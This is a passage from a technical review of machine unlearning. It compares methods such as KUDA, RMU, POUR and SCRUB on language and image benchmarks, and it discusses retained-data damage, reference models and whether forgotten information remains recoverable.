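KUDA and RMU perform practically equally on Zephyr-7B, the model for which Li and colleagues first tuned RMU. On Qwen3-8B, KUDA forgot more than RMU and kept nine more points of MMLU accuracy. Fang and colleagues attribute RMU's weakness there to differences in the model's architecture. Tuning may also have contributed, since they tuned KUDA for each model but generally used published settings for the other methods.

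For MUSE, they combine three measures into a score called the knowledge removal degree (KRD). They rescale each measure so that the original model scores 0 and the retrained model scores 1, cap the rescaled values at 1, and take their harmonic mean. The table shows the results for the strongest methods. PrivLeak is given as an absolute value, so it doesn't distinguish too little forgetting from too much.

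| Benchmark | Version | Verbatim recall | Forgotten knowledge | PrivLeak | KRD | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Original | 99.6 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 0 | 67.0 |
| | Retrained | 14.4 | 28.9 | 0 | 1 | 74.4 |
| | SimNPO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 17.2 | 0.87 | 49.6 |
| | RMU | 7.0 | 30.9 | 20.5 | 0.82 | 58.4 |
| | KUDA | 0.1 | 26.7 | 16.6 | 0.88 | 62.0 |
| News | Original | 58.4 | 63.4 | 99.8 | 0 | 55.0 |
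| | Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 1 | 54.7 |
| | SimNPO | 13.2 | 47.8 | 11.8 | 0.74 | 40.7 |
| | RMU | 18.1 | 32.3 | 93.8 | 0.16 | 39.0 |
| | KUDA | 8.7 | 0.3 | 20.1 | 0.92 | 53.1 |

On both benchmarks, KUDA forgets strongly and has the best retention of the three methods. On News, it scores 0.3 on questions about the forgotten articles, far below the retrained model's 33.3, but the cap hides this excess forgetting.

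The same happens on TOFU. When Fang and colleagues removed 10% of the fictional authors, the retrained model's answers about those authors were on average 72% similar in meaning to the answers given before removal, compared with 15% for KUDA. This contradicts their conclusion that KUDA behaves as if it had never received the forgotten data.

KUDA takes modestly more computation than RMU. Ten epochs on Zephyr-7B took 72 minutes with KUDA and 55 with RMU. KUDA also needs about two hours of causal tracing, which a developer does once per model.

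### Can a weight resolve conflicting gradients?

Fang and colleagues dropped the weight that balances forgetting against retention because, they argue, the two gradients conflict in direction and a weight can change only their sizes. This is true of a single step, but over a whole training run the alignment gradient grows as retained features move, and the direction of the total change shifts from $f$ towards $H^{-1}f$. In the example, full training with a weight produces slightly less displacement than projection.

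KUDA and RMU were compared over 600 steps using a demanding retain set of harmless text from fields close to the hazardous ones. The angle between the forgetting and retention gradients stayed near 90 degrees for KUDA and was mostly between 90 and 120 degrees for RMU. At similar levels of forgetting, MMLU accuracy was 54.5% for KUDA and 51.9% for RMU.

But the angle between the gradients of the two loss terms is a poor measure of the damage. When a weighted loss reaches its minimum, these gradients cancel out, so the angle must be 180 degrees. In the two-weight example, this happens even though the displacement is as small as it can be for that amount of forgetting.

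A more useful test replaced the projection with an ordinary weight and left KUDA's losses unchanged. With the demanding retain set, projection raised MMLU accuracy from 52.5% to 55.5% and lowered WMDP accuracy from 28.6% to 27.4%. On MUSE-Books, it raised retained knowledge from 56.0 to 63.1 at about the same level of forgetting. With RMU's losses, projection did not help, and on MUSE-Books it made both forgetting and retention worse. Each comparison includes only one weighted result, so a different weight or a longer training run might have matched projection. Still, the results suggest that projection has a practical advantage with KUDA's losses.

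### Damage to similar examples

An average over the retain set can hide severe local damage, as MMLU averages did with virology. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, trained a ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups of five classes each. They tried to remove aquarium fish from the fish group and measured accuracy separately on the other four kinds of fish and on the 95 unrelated classes. The table gives training accuracy in per cent, with the average over all 99 retained classes in the last column.

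| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Unrelated classes | All retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 76.7 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Munba | 33.8 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| GDR | 4.9 | 31.9 | 96.1 | 93.5 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 3.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 |
| Their two-stage method | 0.0 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

DELETE, which trains the network to match adjusted outputs of the original model, misclassified nearly all the other fish. It still averaged 94.5% accuracy on the retained images, because those fish make up only 4% of them. Munba, which treats forgetting and retention as two players in a bargaining game, kept 92% accuracy on the other fish, but its average was two points lower than DELETE's.

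The conflict comes partly from the goal. Cheng and colleagues want the network to stop classifying aquarium fish as fish. A network retrained without aquarium fish still classifies them as fish 38% of the time, because it has learned from other fish. A developer who wanted to imitate retraining would therefore prefer Munba, which leaves that rate at 34%, to DELETE, which reduces it to zero.

The two-stage method first raises the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on unrelated classes at its original value. This stage does not constrain the loss on the other fish, and their training accuracy falls to 0.1%. The second stage restores that accuracy with a projected gradient, which removes the components that would change the loss on aquarium fish or on unrelated classes.

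Preserving the average loss on the forgotten images did not keep all of them forgotten. Suppose two of these images each have a loss of 5. If the repair lowers one to 0.1 and raises the other to 9.9, the average is still 5, but the network now classifies one of them correctly. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalize changes in the distribution of losses. They sort the losses before and after the repair and take the root mean square of the differences, which is 4.9 in this example. Without this penalty, accuracy on the training images of aquarium fish rose back to 19%. The penalty kept it at zero, but a smaller trade-off remained, because test accuracy on the other fish was 78% instead of 87%.

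In another of their experiments, which bears on Fang and colleagues' claim about weights, an adaptive weight resolved most of the conflict without any projection. The experiment replaced the two stages with one, in which an automatically adjusted weight limited the loss on all retained images, including the other fish. Training accuracy fell to 7% on aquarium fish and was 98% on the other fish. Compared with the two-stage method, test accuracy was five points lower on the other fish, at 73%, but three points higher on unrelated classes.

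The architecture also matters. With the ResNet-18, SCRUB reduced training accuracy on aquarium fish to 4% but kept only 59% on the other fish. With a vision transformer, it reduced accuracy on aquarium fish to 2% and kept almost 100% on the other fish. The transformer's features probably separate the kinds of fish better, although SCRUB's settings may also have suited it better.

### When similar examples are not the most damaged

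Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, measured damage to similar examples in a different task, unlearning 5,000 randomly chosen images from a CIFAR-10 training set of 40,000. They matched each forgotten image to the retained image of the same class whose features in the original network were most similar by cosine similarity. This gave 4,575 distinct close neighbours.

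The starting point is a method that resets the 30% of weights most important to the forget set and retrains them on the retain set. A weight's importance is the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. The main variant subtracts each weight's importance for retained images before choosing which to reset, so it tends to spare weights important to both sets.

The starting method was 0.49 percentage points less accurate than the retrained network on the whole retain set, but only 0.31 points less accurate on the close neighbours. For the best variant, the gaps were 0.11 and 0.04 points. The gap was smaller on the neighbours in ten of the eleven settings. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the neighbours are typical images, which the network can relearn from many similar ones, while the full retain set also includes rare images that it had to memorize.

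These differences are tiny, since 0.31 points is about 14 of the 4,575 images. But the contrast with the fish experiment makes sense, because the retrained network still classifies 86% of the randomly removed images correctly, so forgetting them hardly requires different outputs for an image and its neighbour. Removing aquarium fish requires the network to classify one fish as a fish and a similar one as something else. Similarity is most harmful when forgetting requires different outputs for inputs with nearly the same features.

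Another variant divided a weight's importance for the forget set by its importance for the retain set. It preserved accuracy but barely forgot: forget-set accuracy stayed almost four points above the retrained network's. The earlier calculation suggests why. If $H$ is diagonal, a weight with forgetting gradient $f_i$ and entry $h_i$ contributes $f_i^2/h_i$ to $k$. A weight that hardly affects either set can therefore have a high ratio $f_i/h_i$ but contribute almost nothing to $k$.

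### Neighbouring facts in language models

Peleg and colleagues tested for damage to neighbouring facts with SUITE, a set of questions sorted into 16 tiers by how close they are to a forgotten topic. When the topic is the Challenger disaster, questions in the closest tier are about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. More distant tiers cover other space missions and unrelated accidents.

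They trained Llama-3.2-3B to unlearn the disaster, using a retain set with no questions from the closest tier. RMU reduced accuracy on that tier from 44% to 0%. Accuracy fell much less on the ten most distant tiers, from 47.6% to 44.8%, and on general knowledge, from 86% to 84%. All six methods reduced accuracy on the closest tier by at least 28 points. The tier is small, probably 25 questions, but a drop this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

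Changing the training data improved both forgetting and retained accuracy. SUITE's own training set adds questions about the shuttle, harmless uses of the word "Challenger", and more ways of asking for the forgotten facts. With this set, GradDiff's average retained accuracy rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, and the share of target facts that questioning could still bring out fell from 16% to 4%. Changing the weight would only move GradDiff along a single trade-off curve, so it could not improve both. RMU was the exception, since suitable questions still brought out every target fact.

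### Comparing methods fairly

A method that forgets more and damages more than another is not necessarily worse, but comparing the two at equal forgetting can show which is better. Suppose method X reaches a forgetting of 10 with a squared displacement of 25, and method Y reaches 3 with a squared displacement of 1. Neither result is better in both respects. If both methods follow the curve $D=F^2/k$, then $k$ is 4 for X and 9 for Y. At a forgetting of 10, Y's squared displacement would be about 11, compared with 25 for X, so Y is the better method.

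Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, make such results comparable by mixing the weights from before and after unlearning:

$$\theta(a)=\theta_o+a(\theta_u-\theta_o).$$

They lower $a$ from 1 until the model recovers a chosen level of retention, then compare how much each method has forgotten. For small changes, mixing multiplies $F$ by $a$ and $D$ by $a^2$, so $F^2/D$ stays the same. The mixed model therefore lies on the same curve as the unlearned one, and the comparison shows which method has the larger $k$. For large changes, this is only an approximation.

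In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, gradient ascent forgot more than NPO but retained less. NPO was better when the two methods were matched on retention. Wang and colleagues also found that careful tuning makes some older methods competitive with newer ones, which suggests that some reported progress comes from better settings. *GRU* (2025) uses their procedure with retention targets of 85%, 90% and 95%, so that a ranking does not depend on a single target.

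Another approach is to draw the whole trade-off curve. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) varies the setting that controls it, shifts all curves to a common starting point and compares the areas under them. Peleg and colleagues vary the learning rate instead. In their tests on the Challenger disaster, higher rates improved forgetting but reduced retention for every method, and no other method beat JensUn++ on both measures.

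The choice of scores matters as much as the matching. On average retain accuracy, DELETE still looks better than Munba on the fish task. Matching the methods on accuracy for the closest retained examples would expose the damage. Forgetting scores can be misleading too. When Peleg and colleagues used RMU with the narrower data to unlearn the disaster, the model revealed 4% of the target facts in response to direct questions but 80% when they also asked indirectly. A comparison matched on direct questions alone would have overstated how much RMU had made the model forget.

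Harmonic means also complicate interpretation because the lowest component dominates them. RMU's KRD on MUSE-News is low, at 0.16, entirely because of PrivLeak. RMU's rescaled values are 1 for verbatim recall, 1 for forgotten knowledge and 0.06 for privacy, with an arithmetic mean of 0.69. The low score is reasonable if privacy is essential, but it is little help in judging a developer's chances of removing copyrighted text.

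A harmonic mean of forgetting and retention determines how much a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. On MUSE-News, CLReg scored 0.572 overall but only 0.424 for retained knowledge. A model that scored 0.572 for both forgetting and retention would have the same overall score, but a hospital that depends on the retained knowledge would not regard the two models as equal.

Such scores can also hide errors. Fang and colleagues report a KRD of 0.68 for NPO on WMDP, but their formula gives 0.46. The reported score puts NPO above SimNPO, which scored 0.57, although NPO forgot less in both subjects.

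## Whether the original model is the right reference

An alignment term penalizes any change in the retained data's features from those of the original model. Retraining without the forget set also changes these features, and the term would penalize that change just as heavily. Using the original model as the reference therefore assumes that the forget set had little effect on how the network represents other data.

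### The case for the original model

A developer who deletes one class of images usually wants the network to treat the other classes as the original model did. Even retraining without the deleted data only approximates this. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, retrained a ResNet-50 without 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy on the retained classes fell from 80.1% to 76.0% on training images and from 76.5% to 75.6% on test images. Most developers would probably accept an unlearned network that kept the original's higher accuracy.

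Using the original model as the reference also makes sense because the old head fits its features. Moving retained features to where a retrained extractor would put them would help only if the head changed too.

The original model is also the more practical reference because it requires no retraining. Retraining took Kim and colleagues 4,667 minutes, compared with 30 for pseudo-labelling, which trains the network to give each forgotten image its most probable remaining class. A developer who had a retrained model could deploy it, so matching its features is mainly of interest to researchers.

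Even a researcher who had a retrained model would first have to undo any rotation between the two networks' features, because matching rotated vectors input by input would spoil the old head's predictions. If $X_r$ and $X_o$ hold the retrained and original features of the same inputs, the rotation or reflection $Q$ that minimizes $\|X_rQ-X_o\|^2$ is

$$Q=UV^\top,\qquad\text{where}\quad X_r^\top X_o=U\Sigma V^\top$$

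is the singular value decomposition.

This step cannot remove every difference. Rotation does not affect CKA scores, yet the retrained networks of Yong and colleagues scored only 0.91 to 0.94 against each other on retained data. Networks that start from the same weights, however, may not need rotating. Yong and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 networks from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, and a developer who fine-tunes a language model can repeat the fine-tuning from the same base model. Researchers can then compare vectors more directly.

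### How deleted data can shape retained features

The main objection to using the original model as the reference is that the forget set helped train the features the network uses for all inputs. If a network learned to detect wheels from pictures of trucks, its features for automobiles depend partly on those pictures. Preserving the automobile features exactly would preserve some of the trucks' influence.

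Triantafillou and colleagues describe a measure of this effect called cross-influence. For a deleted example $x_i$ and another example $x_j$, it is the probability that a model trained with $x_i$ classifies $x_j$ correctly, minus the probability for a model trained without $x_i$. Where cross-influence is zero, deleting $x_i$ is no reason for accuracy on $x_j$ to change. Wrongly labelled images can have a large influence on others, as LAF's weak results on that task suggested.

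Dolgova and colleagues prove that deletion can even make retraining learn a feature the original model never had. In their construction, every label $y$ is 1 or −1, and one simple feature always matches it. The inputs also contain two numbers whose product agrees with the label in the retained data and contradicts it in the forgotten data. If the forget set is 10% of the data, the product is $0.1y$ for retained inputs and $-0.9y$ for forgotten ones. Its average agreement with the label is

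$$0.9\times 0.1-0.1\times 0.9=0,$$

so the original model relies on the simple feature. After deletion, the product predicts every retained label, and as training continues the retrained model comes to rely on it instead. This can happen however small the deleted fraction is. An alignment term would penalize the unlearned model for acquiring the feature that retraining would have given it.

The example is artificial, since the products in the forgotten data are nine times as large as in the retained data. Dolgova and colleagues also retrained small vision transformers without 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, one from each group of related classes. Retraining removed some features and added others in roughly equal measure. The original network was still a good substitute for the retrained ones on unrelated images. With a new head trained to classify flowers, it reached 89.7% accuracy, against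 90.3% for the retrained networks. Eight unlearning methods scored between 75.5% and 89.7%, and all of them were missing more of the retrained networks' features than the original was, some slightly more and others much more.

Kim and colleagues' ImageNet experiment gives the objection more support. They classified pictures of 200 bird species by finding the most similar pictures in feature space. Accuracy was 43.4% with the original network's features, 36.9% with the retrained network's, and 43.3% with those of a network unlearned by pseudo-labelling. The unlearned network therefore kept almost all of an advantage that the deleted classes had probably helped to create. Part of the difference between the original and retrained networks may come from random variation in training or from having less data.

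### An original network among ten retrained ones

In June 2026, Yong and colleagues published a more direct test in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They used seven unlearning methods to remove the airplane class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and compared the results with ten reference networks retrained without airplanes. An eleventh retrained network, not used as a reference, served as a check. Five of the methods target outputs. SSD, for example, shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set. The other two are versions of POUR, which acts on representations.

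The table gives accuracy in per cent and the average CKA with the ten retrained networks, measured on the features that enter the head.

| Network | Accuracy, forgotten | Accuracy, retained | CKA, forgotten | CKA, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.4 | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Held-out retrained | 0.0 | 98.7 | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6 | 84.3 | 0.443 | 0.750 |
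| UNSIR | 0.0 | 27.6 | 0.017 | 0.044 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 97.9 | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 97.4 | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 98.4 | 0.627 | 0.915 |
| POUR-D | 0.0 | 96.9 | 0.630 | 0.891 |

The retrained networks scored between 0.914 and 0.936 on retained images when compared with each other. The original's score of 0.916 lies inside that range, and no unlearned network scored higher. By this measure, the original is about as good a reference for retained data as another retrained network. It is a poor reference for airplanes, where its score of 0.580 is far below the retrained networks' range of 0.777 to 0.836. Alignment methods assume this difference when they anchor only retained inputs.

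However, the forgotten and retained scores cannot be compared directly. CKA subtracts the mean, so the airplane score depends only on how airplanes differ from one another. The retained images come from nine classes, and the large gaps between classes dominate their score. Two networks that separate the same nine classes can score highly even if they arrange the images within each class quite differently.

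To allow for chance, Yong and colleagues resampled the ten retrained networks 10,000 times, computed the range of scores among pairs each time, and counted how often another network's score fell outside that range. They did this for six measures: CKA and the direction of movement on each dataset, and two components of CKA on the forgotten data. They counted a network as detectably different from retraining if its score fell outside the range in at least 95% of samples, and as showing no difference if it did so in at most 5%.

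The held-out network showed no difference on five of the six measures and was inconclusive on the other. All seven unlearned networks were detectably different on all six, except that POUR-P was inconclusive on the two retained measures. A detectable difference can be small. SSD's retained CKA fell outside the range every time, but by less than 0.02. A score inside the range does not prove that a network has forgotten.

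### The direction of movement on retained data

CKA cannot show which way features moved, so Yong and colleagues also computed the change in the average feature vector from the original network to each new one. On airplane images, the unlearned networks moved in roughly the same direction as the retrained ones, with cosines between 0.70 and 0.93. On retained images, the cosines ranged from −0.34 to 0.40. They interpret this as a failure to reproduce retraining.

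The held-out retrained network had a cosine of only 0.54 with the others on retained images, and a short calculation suggests that chance could produce this figure. Suppose deleting airplanes had no effect on retained features, and the original and two retrained networks differed only through random variation in training. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be their deviations from a common average, all of length $\ell$ and perpendicular to one another, as independent vectors in many dimensions nearly are. The cosine between the two movements away from the original would be

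$$\frac{(b-a)^\top(c-a)}{\|b-a\|\,\|c-a\|}=\frac{\ell^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\ell\cdot\sqrt{2}\,\ell}=\frac12 .$$

This value falls within the retrained networks' range of 0.44 to 0.65. Much of their shared movement may therefore be away from the original's random quirks and unrelated to airplanes. Comparing several original networks trained with different seeds would show whether this is so, but Yong and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

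The distances are more informative. Yong and colleagues give each method's movement as a multiple $R$ of the movement in one retrained network. With $\theta$ as the angle between the two movements, the law of cosines gives the distance left between the unlearned and retrained averages:

$$\sqrt{1+R^2-2R\cos\theta}.$$

A network that left its average retained feature unchanged would have a remaining distance of 1.

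| Method | Cosine, retained | Relative movement $R$ | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | −0.35 | 4.58 | 5.0 |
| Boundary Shrink | −0.31 | 4.61 | 5.0 |
| UNSIR | 0.21 | 7.28 | 7.1 |
| Amnesiac | 0.43 | 1.78 | 1.6 |
| SSD | −0.39 | 2.61 | 3.1 |
| POUR-P | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.9 |
| POUR-D | 0.07 | 1.19 | 1.5 |

Six of the seven methods moved the average retained feature further from the retrained model's than it was before unlearning. Leaving it unchanged would have been better on this measure, which is evidence for anchoring retained features to the original model.

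Yong and colleagues found similar disagreements in direction on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with larger networks and vision transformers. Each comparison used a single retrained network. The CIFAR-100 networks also shared no pretrained weights, so some of the disagreement may come from incompatible coordinates.

### POUR

*POUR* (2025) relies on neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's features to gather tightly around evenly spaced class averages late in training. In such a network, a projection can remove one class and keep the rest. Suppose three classes have averages at $(0,1)$, $(0.87,-0.5)$ and $(-0.87,-0.5)$. Deleting the second coordinate moves the first average to zero and leaves the distance between the other two unchanged.

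POUR-P projects the features just before the head and leaves earlier layers unchanged, while POUR-D trains the network further. In Yong and colleagues' tests on airplanes, both came closer to retraining than the output-based methods did, but closed only about a fifth of the gap between the original model's CKA and the held-out network's. A linear probe could still identify most airplanes after POUR-P.

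The remaining discrepancy was concentrated along the direction in which retraining moves the airplane features. This was clear for both POUR versions and the original network when compared with random directions and with differences between retrained networks. For the other methods, the pattern was weaker or the discrepancy extended to all directions.

On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, POUR-P kept the original ResNet-18's retained accuracy of 96.9%, while POUR-D's fell to 65.6%.

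### Relearning airplanes

Yong and colleagues then fine-tuned several networks on five airplane images and counted the epochs until each recognised 90% of the airplanes in the test set. If a network's features still contain what the original learned about airplanes, it should reach 90% in fewer epochs than a retrained network.

| Network | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Retained test accuracy, % |
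|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned airplanes sooner than the retrained networks and kept more of their accuracy on other classes. SCRUB also recovered, but its accuracy on every other class was 0%, so it may just have been labeling every image an airplane. Amnesiac never recovered, although its airplane features were among the least similar to those of the retrained networks. Feature distance from the retrained networks therefore does not by itself predict fast relearning.

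The test does not show that anchoring retained features made relearning easier, because Yong and colleagues did not run the same method with different references for retained data.

### Networks that stay close to the original

On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues compared nine unlearned networks with the original and a retrained network. All nine had a higher CKA with the original than with the retrained one. The table shows the CKA of six of them with the retrained network, measured on everyday objects (Office-Home), birds (CUB) and a mixed collection of photographs and drawings (DomainNet). Forgotten accuracy is in per cent.

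| Network | Accuracy, forgotten | Objects | Birds | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.818 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 9.9 | 0.876 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 0.916 | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 0.907 | 0.832 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive Unlearning | 2.1 | 0.856 | 0.759 | 0.761 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 0.689 | 0.638 | 0.528 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 0.083 | 0.098 | 0.102 |

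Kim and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail to erase information from representations. An unlearned network's greater similarity to the original is weak evidence of this failure, because the unlearned network also keeps the original's random quirks, while a retrained network has its own. *AI Engram* (2026) points out that even two retrained networks do not reach a CKA of 1 with each other. A fairer test is whether unlearning brought a network closer to a retrained one than the original was. Only pseudo-labelling and DUCK, which moves each forgotten image towards the nearest wrong class, did so on all three datasets.

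Another of their experiments supports the conclusion better. Several methods achieved nearly the same output scores when restricted to the last layer as when they updated the whole network, and the two versions had very similar features. Most of those methods' effect on the outputs evidently came from changing the last layer. Not every method behaves this way. *AI Engram* reports one that moved away from the original model and came closest to the retrained model by CKA on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

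How well the original model serves as a reference also depends on what the developer deletes. When Kim and colleagues removed 100 random ImageNet classes, the original and retrained networks had a CKA of 0.88. They suggest that the retrained network learned much the same features from similar classes that remained. When they instead removed the 100 classes most similar to a test dataset, the similarity between the two networks fell, and it fell further when they removed 200 or 300.

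In vision-language models, the original model can be closer to the retrained model than the unlearned models are, even on forgotten inputs. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on 1,000 questions about images and unlearned 100 of them. Because the retrained model started from the same base, they could measure ordinary distances between activations. Of the 170 unlearned models that kept at least 70% accuracy on retained questions, 78% moved closer to the retrained model's scores, but 94% moved further from its activations. Leaving 100 questions out of training probably changes the activations so little that most unlearning updates overshoot.

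### What a high CKA can hide

Even with a CKA of 0.916, retraining might not leave each retained vector near its original position, because CKA does not detect rotations. Behaviour can also change a lot when CKA changes little. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reports that unlearning on harmful text reduced the success rate of harmful-image attacks on LLaVA from 86% to 1%, although CKA with the original model on those images was still 0.95.

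The choice of layer matters too. In Yong and colleagues' ResNet-18, the original model had a CKA similarity of about 0.9 to the retrained model in each of the first three groups of layers, even on airplanes. The methods differed clearly only in the last group. Kim and colleagues consider CKA too insensitive to be useful for deleting a single example, so these results are weak evidence about deleting one person's photograph.

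Researchers also disagree about whether an unlearned model's features should have to resemble the retrained network's. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that unlearned models were not necessarily more similar to the retrained model than the original was, and concluded that successful unlearning does not require this. That is reasonable if only outputs matter, but Dolgova and colleagues' results suggest that similarity matters for models that will be trained further. When they restored missing retrained features to networks unlearned with the method SalUn, most of the lost accuracy on flowers and pets returned. Adding random features did not restore it.

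### Whether retraining gives a well-defined target

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) traces the ideal of matching a retrained model to Cao and Yang. Yu, He and colleagues challenge this ideal in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They show that applying the same unlearning method to two models trained on the same datasets in different orders can make the models diverge, so the method cannot bring both close to a single retrained model.

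Their theorem concerns linear regression and gradient ascent, which raises the squared error on the forget set. Suppose the only forgotten input is $(1,0)$, with label $y$, and the step size is 0.05. Each step changes the first weight from $w$ to $w+0.1(w-y)$, so the difference between two models' first weights grows by 10% per step. A difference of 0.1 becomes 11.7 after 50 steps. At least one of the two weights must then be more than 5 away from the retrained model's first weight, whatever its value.

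Yu and colleagues found a similar dependence on order in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in stages on instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests, then unlearned the refusals. They varied only the position of the refusal stage, so retraining a model without that stage would give the same result for every order. For Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the refusal stage came first and by only 2.9 when it came last. In some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

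The result applies to methods that use only gradients from the forget set, so it does not cover representation alignment, which also uses retained data. An alignment term can stop two models from diverging on retained inputs, but it holds each one near its own starting point, so any differences in retained features that came from their training histories remain.

### Deleting data and removing a capability

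The right reference depends on whether the developer wants to remove specific examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining", or a whole behaviour, which they call "unlearning".

When the goal is to delete specific training examples, the original model is only a substitute for a model retrained without them. How well it substitutes depends on how those examples influenced it. If they are typical and the model did not memorize them, the original is a good reference even for the forgotten inputs. If the model memorized them but they hardly affected other predictions, the original is still a good reference for retained inputs. If they changed predictions elsewhere, as wrong labels often do, preserving the original's features for retained inputs can preserve the error that the developer wants to correct.

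When the goal is to remove a capability, the original model may be a better reference for retained text than a retrained model. A language model trained without any text on dangerous pathogens would probably also contain less information about ordinary microbiology, and a developer who wants to keep that information has no reason to reproduce the gap. Yoon and colleagues call capability removal "policy-driven" because its target depends on a decision about what the model should produce. For some general abilities, there may be no retrained reference. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which a network can learn from almost any image.

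Poisoned training data combine the difficulties of both tasks. A developer may find only some of the corrupted examples. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues in which methods built to delete listed data failed badly in this situation. The undiscovered examples stay in the retain set, where an alignment term would hold their features near those from the corrupted original model.

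## Whether the forgotten information is gone

A model can stop giving an answer and still contain the information needed to produce it. A classifier's head may ignore a pattern still present in the features, and a language model may fail one form of a question but answer another correctly. The usual unlearning scores measure outputs, so they do not distinguish suppressed information from removed information.

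### Unlearning with the last layer alone

To demonstrate the problem, Seo and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of a trained ResNet-18 on a small sample of retained images. Accuracy on the removed class fell to 0% on all three datasets. The table gives the success rate of a membership inference attack on the forgotten images.

| Dataset | Original | Retrained | Only last layer fine-tuned |
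|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

If lower scores are better, the fine-tuned network does better than the retrained one on the first two datasets, even though its features are identical to the original network's. If the score instead had to match the retrained network's, the fine-tuned network would fail on CIFAR-10 but would be hard to distinguish on Tiny-ImageNet, where the scores differ by 0.04.

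*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) gets a similar result with head distillation, which freezes the extractor and trains the head to reproduce the original network's class scores with the forgotten class masked out. The network then does very well on output tests, although every intermediate feature is unchanged.

Yong and colleagues prove that a network can match a retrained network's outputs on all the training data and still have different representations. For example, rotating all the features and applying the same rotation to the head's weights changes the representations but leaves every output the same. Because a rotation neither adds nor removes information, a difference in representations does not prove that a network remembers anything. Proving that requires testing what someone can recover from the features.

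### How a head can forget a class by itself

The last layer is enough because of neural collapse, the clustering of features on which POUR relies. In a collapsed network, the head's weight vector for each class also points in the same direction as that class's average feature.

Suppose the head's weight vectors equal the three class averages used earlier, $(0,1)$, $(0.87,-0.5)$ and $(-0.87,-0.5)$. An image of the first class then scores 1 for its own class and −0.5 for each of the others. Reversing the first weight vector to $(0,-1)$ lowers its own-class score to −1, so the head predicts another class. Images of the second class still score 1 for their own class and only 0.5 for the first. Forget accuracy is 0% and retain accuracy is 100%, even though the features are unchanged.

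In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues prove that unlearning with a reversed gradient produces much the same arrangement if the class averages stay fixed. The forgotten class's weight vector points away from that class's average, and the other weight vectors tilt towards it. Because the proof assumes that the features do not move, it cannot show that they stay fixed in practice.

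Their experiments provide some evidence that they do. After unlearning, the weight vectors of the retained classes still lined up with their averages, but the forgotten class's vector did not. Most of the methods also removed the class from the model's outputs about as well when they could change only the last layer. Fine-tuning the whole network on retained CIFAR-10 images left 47.7% accuracy on the removed class, whereas fine-tuning only the last layer left 0%.

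### The baseline for a linear probe

Gao and colleagues then trained linear probes on labelled images of every class, including the removed ones. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy on the removed classes. NegGrad+ is NegGrad with added training on retained images. The random-label method trains on forgotten images with wrong labels, and SalUn does the same but updates only the weights with the largest gradients of the forgetting loss.

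| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| Retrained | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 54.7 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| UNSIR | 85.3 | 73.6 | 67.6 | 61.1 |

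The networks' own heads classified less than 15% of the removed classes' images correctly in every case, and usually less than 1%. Every probe result would miss a target of 0%, including the result for the retrained network, which never trained on the removed class. The features that network learned from other classes also describe airplanes fairly well, and the probe learns the rest from its own labelled examples.

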